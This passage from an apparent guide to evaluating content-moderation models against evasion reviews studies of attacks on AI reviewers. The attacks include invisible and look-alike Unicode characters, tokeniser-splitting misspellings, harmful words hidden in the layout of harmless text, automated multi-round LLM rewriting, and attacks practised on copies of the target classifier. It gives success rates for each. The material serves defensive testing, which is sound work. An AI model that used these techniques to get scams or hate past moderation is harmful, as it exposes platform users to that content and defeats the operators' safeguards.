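| Evasion rate, all ads | 500 ÷ 1,000 = 50% | How many violating ads pass and still work if advertisers change every one? |
| Evasion rate, caught ads only | 240 ÷ 700 = 34% | How often does changing a rejected ad get it through? |

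The 34% measures only the effect of the changes, because ads that would have passed anyway can't raise it. Morris and colleagues use this approach, attacking only texts that the classifier had judged correctly. Yang and colleagues count every changed text that passes, including any that the reviewer would have missed without the changes.

Changing an ad can also backfire. Of the 300 ads that passed unchanged, only 260 still pass and make sense after the changes. A sensible advertiser would submit every ad as written and change only the rejected ones, which would get 300 + 240 = 540 ads through, or 54%. If *m* is the direct miss rate and *e* is the evasion rate among caught ads, the share that gets through this way is:

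*m* + (1 − *m*) × *e*

Suppose a second reviewer misses only 5% of the unchanged ads, but 40% of those it catches get past it once they are changed. It is easier to fool than the first reviewer, yet only 43% of violating ads would get past it overall, compared with 54% for the first. An operator choosing between the two should compare these combined shares. An engineer checking whether a fix for disguised text has worked should look at *e*.

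The number of ads limits how precise these rates can be. With 700 caught ads, the 95% margin of error on the 34% is about 3.5 percentage points. For a single category with 50 caught ads, it is about 13 points, so an apparent difference between two categories may be due to chance.

Many tests use a model instead of human judges to save money. Suppose the model correctly accepts a share *t* of the 500 ads that kept their message and wrongly accepts a share *f* of the 60 that lost it. The measured evasion rate is then (500*t* + 60*f*) ÷ 1,000. With *t* at 90% and *f* at 30%, it is 46.8% instead of 50%. If the ads used a code that the model often misjudged, *t* might fall to 60% and the measured rate to 31.8%. Coded language would then look like a weaker attack even though just as many readable ads had passed.

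Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are still 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. Overall accuracy is therefore not enough, and people need to check a sample of the judge's decisions separately for each reviewer and each kind of change.

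Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHarmBench*, checked the model they used to judge whether a rewrite that passed moderation still conveyed its harmful message. People agreed with 83.8% of the judge's decisions that a rewrite was harmful, but it identified only 64.0% of the rewrites that people considered harmful. Jian and colleagues call their evasion rates a conservative lower bound, which is correct only if the harmful rewrites the judge missed outnumber the harmless ones it labelled harmful.

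### Counting repeated tries

If every try has the same chance *p* of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With a 30% chance per try, five tries succeed 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% of the time.

But an average of 30% can hide large differences between ads. Suppose half of the ads have a 60% chance of getting through on each try and the other half have none. The average is still 30%, but five tries get only 49% of the ads through. If 30% of the ads always pass and the rest never do, five tries get no more ads through than one try does. The tester therefore has to estimate each ad's chance of success within *k* tries and average the results, instead of putting the average *p* into the formula.

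Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to jailbreaks in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They try each harmful request many times, then fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, to how the chance of success varies across requests. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate within 1,000 tries with an average error of under 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. How fast the rate climbs with more tries depends mainly on how many requests have almost no chance of success, so the ranking of attacks can change. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on the first try but was ahead by the fifteenth.

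Tries on the same ad are rarely independent either. Near-copies tend to get the same verdict, so extra tries help less than the formula implies, though an attacker who learns from each rejection can make them help more. The most reliable approach is to make the tries as a real attacker would and report the share of ads that pass within one try, within two, and so on up to *k*.

Comparing success rates based on different numbers of tries can be very misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a jailbreaking paper that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a rival. The jailbreaking researchers drew 392 responses to each request with their own method and picked the most promising, but drew only one with the rival. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 responses about 98% of the time.

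Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unaltered harmful requests to one model 50 times each, with its randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. An earlier study reported 88% on that model for the best of 17 jailbreaking methods, though it used a different judge. A moderation test needs the same kind of control. If an attack gets twenty tries per ad, the tester should also submit the unchanged ad twenty times to see how often it passes by chance.

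### What a stricter threshold costs

The rarer violations are, the more permitted ads a stricter (lower) threshold will wrongly flag, because even a small error rate produces many mistakes when nearly all ads are permitted.

Suppose a platform reviews one million ads, and 10,000 of them (1%) violate its policy. At one threshold, the reviewer catches 70% of the violating ads and blocks 0.5% of the permitted ones. At a stricter threshold, it catches 85% of the violating ads and blocks 2% of the permitted ones.

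| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Violating ads caught | 7,000 | 8,500 |
| Violating ads missed | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Permitted ads wrongly blocked | 4,950 | 19,800 |
| Precision | 59% | 30% |

At the looser threshold, 7,000 of the 11,950 blocked ads are violations, so precision is about 59%. The stricter threshold catches 1,500 more violating ads but wrongly blocks 14,850 more permitted ones, about ten for each extra catch. A platform might accept that many wrongful blocks to stop scams that empty people's savings, but not to stop exaggerated discounts. It could also send the additional 16,350 ads to human reviewers instead of blocking them automatically.

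With *v* as the share of ads that violate the policy, *d* as the share of those that the reviewer catches, and *f* as the false block rate, the general formula is:

precision = *vd* ÷ [*vd* + (1 − *v*)*f*]

A test set with equal numbers of violating and permitted ads (*v* = 50%) understates how much precision is lost with the stricter threshold. Precision falls only from 99% at the looser threshold to 98% at the stricter one, so the stricter threshold looks like an obvious improvement.

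A stricter threshold may also help less against disguised ads than against undisguised ones. If the disguise gives a scam the same score as an honest ad, no threshold can separate them. Yang and colleagues tried a range of thresholds on two services that return scores and found that even the best settings gave limited protection against their attack. The tester should therefore repeat the attack at each threshold being considered.

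### Reading a published rate

Jian and colleagues report that, after twelve rounds of rewriting, an average of 80.3% of their violating texts got past seven leading LLMs with their message intact. Before any rewriting, the average direct miss rate was 38.4%. If another test reported an evasion rate of 20% for a different reviewer, that would not show that the second reviewer was better. A reader should check the following details before comparing the two:

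- How did the testers choose the violating items? Jian and colleagues used 5,002 Chinese texts that had already escaped moderation on real platforms and that users later reported. The direct miss rate would probably be lower on ordinary violations, most of which nobody has disguised.

- How lenient was the reviewer's prompt? In this test, the prompts told the models to pass content when the evidence was insufficient. Jian and colleagues used the same prompts before and after rewriting, so they argue that leniency alone can't explain the increase. It may still have contributed, because under such a rule a rewrite only has to create doubt.

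- Who decided whether the message survived? If a model did, the testers should publish its error rates against human judgements.

- Which model versions did they test? Yang and colleagues included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, whereas Jian and colleagues used GPT-5.5. Operators need to repeat a test on the version they run, since a newer model may handle the same attack better or worse.

- What could the attacker see? Jian and colleagues gave the attacking model the reviewer's written reason for each verdict. An attacker who sees only "rejected" has less to work with and would probably need more tries.

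- How capable was the attacker? With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the reviewer, the evasion rate was 73.0% when DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp ran the attack, 39.9% with Qwen3-32B and 12.3% with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 did poorly largely because it refused, gave warnings or wrote harmless versions for about 79% of the texts.

- Did competing attacks have to meet the same limits? One of the word-swapping programs that Morris and colleagues studied had a higher published success rate than the other. When they held both to the same limits on meaning and grammar, the other program's search method was more successful.

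- How many tries did the attacker get, and does the rate include items that passed unchanged?

- How often did the reviewer block permitted content? Jian and colleagues did not measure this. A reviewer that blocked every submission would have an evasion rate of zero.

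## Testing changes to spelling, characters and layout

An advertiser can change the text a model receives without changing what people see on a phone. Computers store every character as a number, usually under a standard called Unicode, which covers more than 140,000 characters. Display software turns these numbers into shapes on a screen, while a tokeniser uses different rules to split the same numbers into tokens for the model.

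### Where the screen and the model's input diverge

A look-alike letter can break a word into uncommon tokens, and some are impossible to spot, such as the Cyrillic "а", which has the same shape as the Latin "a" in most fonts. Unicode also contains characters with no width, some of which control how neighbouring letters join. Inserting one into "giveaway" doesn't change how the word looks but may make the tokeniser split it in two.

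Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, describe two further changes that people can't see. Unicode has control characters that let Hebrew, which runs from right to left, share a line with English. By misusing them, a sender can store letters in one order and have the screen show them in another. The model receives the stored order. Other control characters, such as backspace, remove text from the display but leave it in the model's input. (The paper's own title contains 1,000 invisible characters.)

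How much damage an unfamiliar character does depends partly on the tokeniser. Many older tokenisers replaced any character they had no entry for with an "unknown" marker, and the model could lose the whole word. Newer ones can usually break the character into smaller units, so the model loses less information.

Other changes, such as a dot or space in the middle of a word, are visible but barely hinder reading. Layout can disguise a whole phrase by stacking its words in a column. People read down the column, but the model receives the text line by line, so the rest of each line comes between the words.

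Invisible characters can also keep a text from people who search for it. When Boucher and colleagues searched Google for "The meaning of life", they got about 990 million results. The same phrase with 250 invisible characters added returned none until they reported the problem. A seller who disguises a listing's title this way may therefore lose buyers who search for it. An advertiser doesn't have this problem, because the platform delivers the ad to its audience.

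### Early tests on trained classifiers

In February 2017, soon after Google put a demonstration of its Perspective service online, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues took nine abusive phrases from the demonstration site and altered the worst words by doubling a letter, swapping two letters, or adding dots or spaces (*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, 2017). Perspective scored the original phrases at 79% to 91% toxic and the altered versions at 2% to 20%.

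Nine phrases are too few to establish an evasion rate, especially as the researchers kept trying changes until the score dropped. But they noticed that misspellings that worked in one phrase tended to work in others, so an attacker could compile a list and reuse it. When they made the phrases harmless by adding "not", as in "not stupid", the scores stayed at 65% to 84%, so Perspective's scores evidently depended more on particular words than on what the sentences meant. Perspective gave most misspelled or random words a score of 34%, so misspelling an insult replaced strong evidence of abuse with weak evidence.

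*Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) describes a similar gap for look-alike characters. Replacing characters with look-alikes sharply reduced the performance of language-processing models on several tasks but affected human readers only mildly or not at all. An attacker can make these swaps without knowing the language, so the method works as well in a language that the platform's staff can't read.

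Boucher and colleagues tested their hidden changes on a toxicity classifier published by IBM, using 250 toxic comments from Wikipedia discussions and up to five changes in each. Look-alike characters, reordering and deletion reduced its performance by up to 75%. Invisible characters had no effect, probably because the classifier's tokeniser discards them. Other classifiers may not do the same, since invisible characters worked against some of the other models in the study.

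The attack needed roughly 350 queries per sentence, because a search program started with 32 versions of each sentence and improved them over as many as ten rounds. Few platforms would let an ordinary account submit that many versions of an ad, although an attacker could run the search on a downloaded model and hope that the result also worked on the platform's model. Hiding the model's probabilities would have helped very little. On a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the attack succeeded up to 80.0% of the time when the attacker could see the probabilities and 79.6% when the attacker saw only the model's answer.

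Scammers were using zero-width characters before researchers studied them. Boucher and colleagues mention a 2018 discussion among the developers of SpamAssassin, an email filter, about their use in sextortion emails. *Fall of Giants* (2021) reports that in late 2018 the security firm Avanan found phishers getting past Microsoft's protections for Office 365 by putting zero-width characters inside malicious links.

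### Why the tokeniser matters

Adding a single letter to a word can defeat one classifier but not another. In *The TokenBreak Attack*, Evans, Schulz and Yeung (2025) of the security company HiddenLayer traced this difference to the tokeniser. They added letters to words in texts that classifiers are meant to catch, such as spam, toxic comments and prompt injections, but the intended recipient could still understand the words. Models with two common types of tokeniser, byte pair encoding (BPE) and WordPiece, were vulnerable, while models with a third type, Unigram, were not.

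Tokenizers differ in how they split words. BPE starts from single characters and merges pairs that often occur together. WordPiece usually starts at the left of a word, takes the longest piece in its vocabulary, then repeats this with the rest. Neither revises an early choice that leaves the rest of the word badly split. Unigram compares ways of splitting the whole word and picks the most probable.

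Suppose an ad contains the misspelling "agiveaway". A tokeniser that works from left to right might split this into "ag", "ive" and "away", none of which suggests a giveaway. A Unigram tokeniser would more likely split it into "a" and "giveaway", because "giveaway" is a common word. The classifier then receives the token it learned to associate with scams.

The type of tokeniser normally goes with the model family, so an operator can look it up before testing. But not every model that uses a vulnerable tokeniser will fail. In the prompt-injection case, the attack is useful only because the target, itself a language model, can still interpret a word that the classifier no longer recognises. This fits the test by Fillies and colleagues, in which look-alike letters got very few false statements past seven LLMs.

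In a staged system, this makes the small classifier at the front a better target than the LLM behind it, and a test that submits altered ads directly to the LLM would miss the problem.

Large models have weaknesses of their own, but an attacker can't always exploit them with text. Furniturewala and Zubiaga changed Llama Guard 2's verdicts on 80% of 2,000 texts by slightly adjusting the numbers that represent each token inside the model. The adjusted numbers don't correspond to any text that someone could post, so a high success rate of this kind is weak evidence of how often attackers would succeed on a platform. Attacks that the researchers had built against two families of smaller classifiers had almost no effect on Llama Guard 2.

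### Hiding a message in the layout

Yang and colleagues' method, human-perceptible adversarial attacks (HPAA), spreads the words of a harmful phrase through a harmless text, such as a positive hotel review, and makes them stand out so that people notice them. The moderation system receives mostly harmless text.

The researchers varied the method in three ways. They kept the harmful words whole or broke them into fragments (three settings), arranged them in columns, in diagonals or at random (six settings), and gave them one of six styles, such as bold type or a coloured background. They then used two rounds of user studies to narrow the 108 combinations down to the ones that people could read.

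In the first round, 120 participants compared pairs of passages that hid the same phrase in different ways and chose the one where the phrase was easier to recognise. The 21 best combinations went on to the second round, where 250 people read passages on their phones, reported whether they had seen anything harmful, and typed out what they found.

The typed answers were necessary because participants' own reports were sometimes wrong. Some said they had recognised everything but typed words from the harmless review, while others reported only partial recognition but typed the whole phrase. Correcting for this lowered the average recognition rate from 83% to 80%. The ten combinations that reached the required 80% became the attack's final set.

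The researchers tried these on thirteen moderation systems from six companies. Some were services built for moderation, such as Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety. Others were models trained to label unsafe text, such as Meta's Llama Guard 3, or general-purpose models such as GPT-4o. The attacker saw only whether each text passed.

The first test allowed one try per text and used the combination that people recognised most often, at 92%. Llama Guard 3 had detected 75% to 98% of the original phrases, depending on the category of harm, but detected none of the altered versions. GPT-4o's detection rate fell from 89–100% to 2–4%. Azure did best, but its rate still fell from 61–89% to 12–17%. Yang and colleagues write that one-try evasion reached "up to" 83.33%, but this is the lowest rate in their results by system and category, recorded for Azure on sexual content.

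With three tries, the attacker worked down a ranked list of combinations and stopped as soon as one passed. Evasion reached up to 100%, and at least 86% of participants could recognise the phrase in each combination used. Without highlighting, which some platforms don't offer, the maximum was still 100%, with recognition of at least 84%. An ordinary account can easily make three submissions, and the attacker only needs to know whether each one was rejected.

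Older trained classifiers held up slightly better than some of the newer systems. In a separate test, four of these classifiers caught only 60% to 69% of the original phrases, and detection fell to 15% to 20% after one query and 12% to 16% after three. These results are an exception to the paper's headline claim that three queries brought detection below 1% across the evaluated systems.

### How much comes from harmless text

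Much of the effect doesn't depend on layout. When Yang and colleagues mixed the harmful words into harmless text, about 70% of the samples got past Perspective, and adding visual emphasis raised this to 99%. *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos, 2019) had already described attacks on toxicity classifiers that work by "diluting the toxicity signal", and the good-word attacks on spam filters exploited the same weakness.

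A plot of the samples' embeddings suggests why dilution works. Samples with only 10% of the harmless words remaining appeared among the toxic texts, while those with 90% appeared among the harmless reviews. The embedding reflected what most of the text was about, despite a few abusive words.

The further rise from 70% to 99% is harder to explain. Perspective scores text, so highlighting can't affect the score directly. The highlighting markup might have disrupted the scoring, or the words might have been arranged differently in the two conditions. An operator can find out which change is responsible by adding them one at a time, starting with the harmless text, then the arrangement, then the styling. The attack needs emphasis regardless of its effect on the score, because readers rely on it to find the message.

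### Comparison with older attacks

Yang and colleagues ran three older attack programs, DeepWordBug, TextBugger and a version of TextFooler, on the same systems. These programs misspell or replace individual words. Their evasion rates ranged from 5% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 63% on the smaller version of ShieldGemma, Google's family of moderation models. But these rates include texts that the systems would have missed even without the changes.

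The table compares them with the direct miss rates for the ten systems with published figures by category. The first and last columns are averages across the five harm categories, weighted by the number of texts in each, as inferred from the published percentages.

| System | Passed unchanged | Passed after older attacks | Passed after one try of HPAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 46% | 38% | 100% |
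| Perspective | 28% | 32–33% | 98% |
| Enkrypt AI | 25% | 25–27% | 100% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 23% | 33–34% | 87% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 22–23% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12% | 19–22% | over 99% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 12% | 19% | 98% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 11% | 17–18% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 8–10% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4% | 5–8% | 91% |

The older attacks appear to have added at most about ten percentage points. They added almost nothing for Enkrypt AI, and for ShieldGemma 9B the rate was lower after the attacks than before. The two columns are only roughly comparable, because the percentages for the older attacks are consistent with a set of 249 texts and those for unchanged texts with a set of about 400. The lower rate for ShieldGemma 9B therefore probably doesn't mean that misspelling helped the model.

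Direct misses also affect the HPAA figures. ShieldGemma 9B passed nearly half of the phrases before they were disguised, so its 100% overstates the attack's effect. GPT-4o's 97% is much stronger evidence of that effect, because GPT-4o had caught almost all of the phrases in their original form.

The comparison suggests that an operator running a system like GPT-4o should put more testing effort into diluted and rearranged text than into spelling. Misspellings may still defeat other reviewers. Some classifiers failed badly in the early tests, which tailored each change to the classifier under attack. Changes to the words themselves, such as homophones and coded terms, need a separate test.

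### What the HPAA results leave open

The harmful phrases in the main test were all ten words or fewer. They covered hate, threats, sexual content, self-harm and insults, but not scams or banned goods. An insult can hurt as soon as its target notices it, but a scam ad also has to persuade someone to click, and few people would trust an offer that they had to pick out of a hotel review. An ad platform would therefore need to test, for its own kinds of violation, whether people recognize the hidden message and whether it persuades them.

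The researchers tested longer phrases, with up to 20 harmful words, only on Perspective and Azure, and between 96% and 100% of samples got past them. Azure's rates were higher than in the main test, where it let through 83% to 88%. The researchers acknowledge that results vary between test settings, so an operator should treat each figure as approximate.

The recognition rates come from people who knew they were looking for harmful language. To find out whether the warning alone made people report harmful content, the researchers ran two surveys with only harmless text. Participants flagged it about 3% of the time, so guessing probably doesn't explain the high recognition rates. The surveys don't show how many people would notice the phrase without a warning, but someone scrolling through a feed would probably notice less.

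The attack also depends on what a platform lets users do. Yang and colleagues surveyed the formatting available on Reddit, X, Discord, Stack Overflow and YouTube, and found, for example, that YouTube comments support fewer of the styles than posts on X. Users can still type capital letters on a platform that strips out all formatting, and about 80% of participants recognised the phrase in one combination that used only capitals. Length limits probably matter more for ads, since a short headline in a fixed font has no room for a harmless review but a long product description does.

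The choice of models is another limitation. Besides GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, the general-purpose models tested were small and cheap, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Amazon's Nova Lite 2.0. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite caught about 9% of the altered samples on the first try and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash caught fewer than 1%, but two models are too few to show that newer ones do better.

### Testing what people actually see

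These systems all worked on text, without an image of how it looked on a screen. Boucher and colleagues tried using images in machine translation. For each type of change, they turned 500 altered sentences into images, used software to read the words back, and passed the result to a translation model. This undid all the changes made with invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those made with look-alikes. It also lowered the quality of ordinary translations by 6.2%, because the software sometimes misread normal text.

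The same step would do less against HPAA. Software that extracts text from an image usually outputs plain text, so the colour and bold type would be lost again and the harmful words would still be scattered through the review. A model that takes the screenshot as input would receive the layout, but it would have to detect that a few emphasised words form a separate message. Success on the translation test doesn't show that it would. Yang and colleagues think operators will have to build rules about such layouts into the model.

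A test also has to confirm that the altered text reaches its audience intact. For *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), the researchers sent messages containing invisible and look-alike characters over SMS and its newer replacement, RCS. The characters survived delivery, and the messages looked identical on Android and iOS.

Platforms handle invisible characters differently. One might remove them when it saves a post, so the attack fails before the review starts. Another might remove them only from the copy that goes to the reviewer, so the public version keeps them, which may hide the post from keyword searches that moderators run later. For each altered item, the tester should therefore save the text as submitted, the text as the model received it after normalisation, and a screenshot of the published version. If a disguised ad passes, comparing the three shows whether the model failed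 to understand the text or an earlier step had damaged it.

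## Testing rewording and coded language

A substitution table or a language model can often restore a respelled word, but rewording removes the original word. The reviewer then has to work out what the writer means, sometimes using knowledge that isn't in the text.

### No standard form to restore

Homophones are the closest to altered spelling, because a reviewer could in principle convert the text to sounds and then back to the intended words. The second step is difficult because many Chinese characters share the same sound. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, give an example from Google Maps, where some Chinese-speaking customers hide complaints about restaurants. "Newspaper eat" is a translation of *bao chi*, which sounds roughly like *bu hao chi* ("not tasty") said quickly. To decode it, a reader has to translate the phrase into Chinese, say it aloud, and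 guess from the context of a restaurant review that it describes the food.

An LLM reviewer has a good chance of catching a paraphrase, since the meaning is unchanged. Metaphor is harder to catch because the literal reading already makes sense, so nothing signals a second one. The meaning of community slang depends on an agreement between people, which the text alone may not reveal.

Rewording also costs the writer some readers. Fillies and colleagues express this trade-off as a formula. For a text with *d* changes, let *U*(*d*) be the share of readers who understand it and *D*(*d*) the chance that the reviewer detects it. The writer's best choice is the *d* that maximises:

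*U*(*d*) × [1 − *D*(*d*)]

Suppose that with one coded word, 95% of readers understand the text and it gets past the reviewer 30% of the time. On average, about 29% of readers would then receive and understand it. With three coded words, the rates might be 70% and 60%, which gives 42%. With five, they might be 30% and 90%, which gives 27%. Of these options, three coded words would work best for the writer.

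In the COVID-19 test by Fillies and colleagues, paraphrasing single words was much less effective than using code words. Getting half of the false statements past five of the seven models took between 3.4 and 4.4 paraphrased words. For the other two models, the estimate was above the test's maximum of five words. But a writer who can see the verdicts may reword the whole text and keep trying.

### Twelve rounds of rewriting

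Jian and colleagues at Alibaba built EvoHarmBench, which automates an adaptive attack by revising content in response to the reviewer's earlier verdicts. Its 5,002 texts come from Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms, and all had already escaped moderation. An LLM selected texts that showed signs of disguise. Two moderation experts then independently labelled each text's category, plain meaning and method of disguise, and a third checked the labels.

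The five categories, with about 1,000 texts each, are advertising that diverts customers to outside contacts, gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography, and spam. Within each category, the researchers grouped texts with similar meanings, which produced 229 clusters in all, each with 5 to 25 texts. The attack had to find one rewriting strategy for each cluster, as a seller with many similar listings would want one method that works on all of them.

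In each round, a rewriting model applies the current strategy to the texts in the cluster. The reviewer being tested returns a verdict and a short reason for each rewrite. A comparison model compares the rewrite with its original and rates from 1 to 5 how well the harmful message has survived. A reflection model then diagnoses failures, such as rewrites that the reviewer still recognises or that have lost the message, and proposes a new strategy. The new strategy replaces the old one only if it scores higher on the same texts. In the main test, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp served as the rewriting, comparison and reflection models.

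To count as a success, a rewrite must pass the reviewer and stay readable. Let *b* be 1 if the reviewer passes the rewrite and 0 if it blocks it. The comparison model's rating *s* becomes *c* = (*s* − 1) ÷ 4, which runs from 0 to 1. For *n* texts, the rate is:

readable success = (number of rewrites with *b* = 1 and *c* ≥ 0.5) ÷ *n*

A rating of 3 or more is therefore enough. This evasion rate covers all items, so it includes texts that the reviewer missed even in their original form.

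| Reviewer | Direct miss rate | Evasion rate after 12 rounds | Abuse only | Gambling and fraud only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% | 46.8% | 97.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% | 57.4% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% | 48.3% | 71.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% | 62.2% | 92.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% | 73.1% | 97.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% | 71.1% | 95.1% |
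| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% | 78.6% | 90.5% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% | 62.5% | 89.8% |

The last two columns are evasion rates after twelve rounds. The reviewers originally passed 38.4% of the texts unchanged, so those texts account for at most 38.4 of the 80.3 points. At least 41.9 points come from the 61.6% of texts that the reviewers originally caught, which means rewriting got at least 68% of those through.

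The average evasion rate was highest for pornography (91.7%) and lowest for abuse, with advertising (82.2%) and spam (78.0%) in between. Jian and colleagues suggest that pornography and gambling leave more room for coded expressions. When an operator chooses a model, the evasion rate for a particular category can matter more than the overall rate. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have similar overall rates, but GPT-5.5 let through nearly all of the rewritten gambling and fraud texts, while more than a quarter of those tested on Gemini were either blocked or had lost their original message.

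Success rose quickly in the early rounds and then levelled off, so a limit on resubmissions would have to be tight to make much difference. However, the attacker needs about 260 verdicts if every text in an average cluster of 22 goes to the reviewer in each of twelve rounds. A platform might soon close an account with that many rejections.

Jian and colleagues also tried fine-tuning three small open models on 5,000 real moderation decisions, half of them on harmful content. The evasion rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1% for Qwen3-4B, but rose from 91.2% to 91.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 90.6% to 92.5% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The training examples were ordinary platform content, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on the attack's rewrites would have worked better.

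### How far to trust the 80%

The direct miss rates are rather encouraging for LLM review, because the people who posted these texts had already disguised them. The seven models caught about 62% of texts that had got past a platform's own moderation, even when instructed to pass doubtful cases. But the test included no permitted texts, so it did not measure how often the models would wrongly block them.

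The prompts and the comparison model also apply different standards. The prompt on diverting customers allows vague invitations to get in touch if they contain no identifiable way of doing so, and it requires clear evidence in the text before the reviewer blocks anything. For the same category, the comparison model rates a rewrite 3, which counts as readable, when a person could recover the contact details only with considerable reasoning. A reviewer could therefore follow its instructions correctly and still be marked as missing a violation.

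The comparison model also saw each original, so it may have recognised messages that customers would scroll past.

People checked the comparison model's ratings of 438 rewrites that had passed moderation. The model rated 272 of them readable, but 44 of those had lost their message. It rejected the other 166, although 128 of those had kept it. The model therefore undercounts the rewrites that kept their message in this sample, which is why Jian and colleagues call their evasion rates a lower bound.

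However, they had sampled equal numbers from above and below the cut-off, before removing those that had failed moderation. Readable rewrites are far more common in the main results. If the comparison model makes errors at the same rates there, about 13 of the 80.3 points are false successes. The other 19.7% of texts include rewrites that the reviewer blocked and rewrites that passed but had supposedly lost their message. Even if all of them had passed, correcting the errors would add back only about 15 points. On that assumption, people would have found a rate between 67% and 83%. That is still far above 38.4%, but the published average may be too high.

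The researchers let the attacker read the reviewer's reasons. They also tuned each strategy and measured its success on the same texts, so the results don't show how well it would work on the seller's next batch of listings. All the data are Chinese, so the rates may not apply to languages with fewer homophones.

The paper's list of the ten most vulnerable clusters also needs checking. Several of them supposedly went from a direct miss rate near zero to an evasion rate above 85%. But the pornography clusters on the list have rates of 86% to 88%, below the category's average of 91.7%. Clusters below the average can't be the most vulnerable, so the list is inconsistent with the main results.

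The results depended more on the attacking model than on the reviewer. When Qwen3-32B replaced DeepSeek as the attacker against Gemini 3.1 Pro, it could complete the process but succeeded only 39.9% of the time. GPT-5.5 succeeded 12.3% of the time, largely because it rewrote only about one text in five as asked. About three in five of those rewrites succeeded. A tester who uses a well-guarded model to write attacks could easily mistake its refusals for strength in the reviewer.

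The replacement models also took over judging whether the message was preserved, so some of the drop may come from stricter judging.

### Word swaps and paraphrases against trained classifiers

An English-language test shows how much the result depends on intent preservation, the requirement that people still recognise the violating message. In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) attacked three trained classifiers: Google's Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and the open model TweetHate. They used 120 hateful texts written by LLMs, all of which the three classifiers had flagged.

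The most successful method was TextFooler, which replaces the words that most affect the classifier's score with near-synonyms. It got about 97% of the texts past each classifier. The researchers also asked a small language model, BLOOMZ-3B, to paraphrase whole texts. Three of the researchers then checked whether samples of the results were still hateful and aimed at the same group.

Many of TextFooler's failures came from changing the name of the group, so the researchers ran it again without letting it change those words. The table shows the share of texts that passed, then an estimate of the share that passed and stayed equally hateful. The estimate is the pass rate multiplied by the share of texts the judges accepted in samples of at most 30.

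| Attack | Perspective | OpenAI moderation | TweetHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 97% → 71% | 97% → 90% | 98% → 84% |
| TextFooler, group names unchanged | 85% → 81% | 96% → 92% | 95% → 95% |
| Paraphrase | 82% → 29% | 94% → 42% | 83% → 33% |

The restricted version of TextFooler passed less often but probably got more hate speech through. Paraphrasing looked nearly as effective as word swaps before the judges read the results, but less effective afterward. It needed far fewer queries, at 11 to 19 per text compared with 207 to 329 for the unrestricted TextFooler. The poor results may be due more to the paraphraser used than to paraphrasing itself. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* and suspected that BLOOMZ-3B's safety training had removed some of the hate.

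Becker and colleagues also found that when the original team chose the 120 texts, it used a threshold of 0.055 for OpenAI's service, but it used 0.37 to decide whether an attack had worked. Six of the texts therefore counted as successes before anyone changed them. With a new sample and consistent thresholds, success rates were about 6 percentage points lower on average for OpenAI's service and TweetHate, although the ranking of the attacks barely changed.

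The replication used a September 2024 version of a newer OpenAI moderation model. On the original texts, most attacks did slightly worse against it. Success rates changed by about 5 points on average, and the restricted TextFooler's rate fell by 13. The least effective attack, which only misspells words, still worked on 71% of the original texts and 67% of the new sample.

### Tuning on one reviewer to get past another

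An attacker may not need many verdicts from the target platform, because attacks that work against one reviewer can also work against another. Jian and colleagues took 1,000 final rewrites made against each of GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and submitted them unchanged to the other two models. Between 48.7% and 55.4% passed with their message intact, which is 66% to 73% of the success rate against the original reviewer.

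Those percentages overstate how much of the attack transfers, because many of the texts would have passed the second reviewer anyway. GPT-5.5 missed 31.7% of the unmodified texts. It missed 48.7% after they were rewritten using Claude as the test target, 52.8% using Gemini, and 73.1% using GPT-5.5 itself. Across all six pairs of models, transferred rewrites produced roughly 40% to 50% of the gain from attacking the target directly. A scammer can therefore practise on one commercial model and expect some benefit on a platform that uses another.

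Attackers can also train a copy of the reviewer and practice on it. Shen and colleagues ran about 5,800 texts through each of the three classifiers, then trained two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to reproduce the results. On texts held back from training, the copies agreed with the originals 93% to 96% of the time. Becker and colleagues achieved similar agreement.

The researchers then ran TextFooler against each copy and submitted only the finished text to the real classifier. This text passed between 21% and 50% of the time, compared with about 97% when TextFooler could query the real classifier throughout. A copy can agree with the original on nearly all ordinary text and still make different mistakes on altered text. The RoBERTa copy of TweetHate agreed with the original only slightly more often than the BERT copy did (96% versus 93%), but text altered to fool it also fooled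 TweetHate more than twice as often (50% versus 21%), possibly because TweetHate is itself a RoBERTa model.

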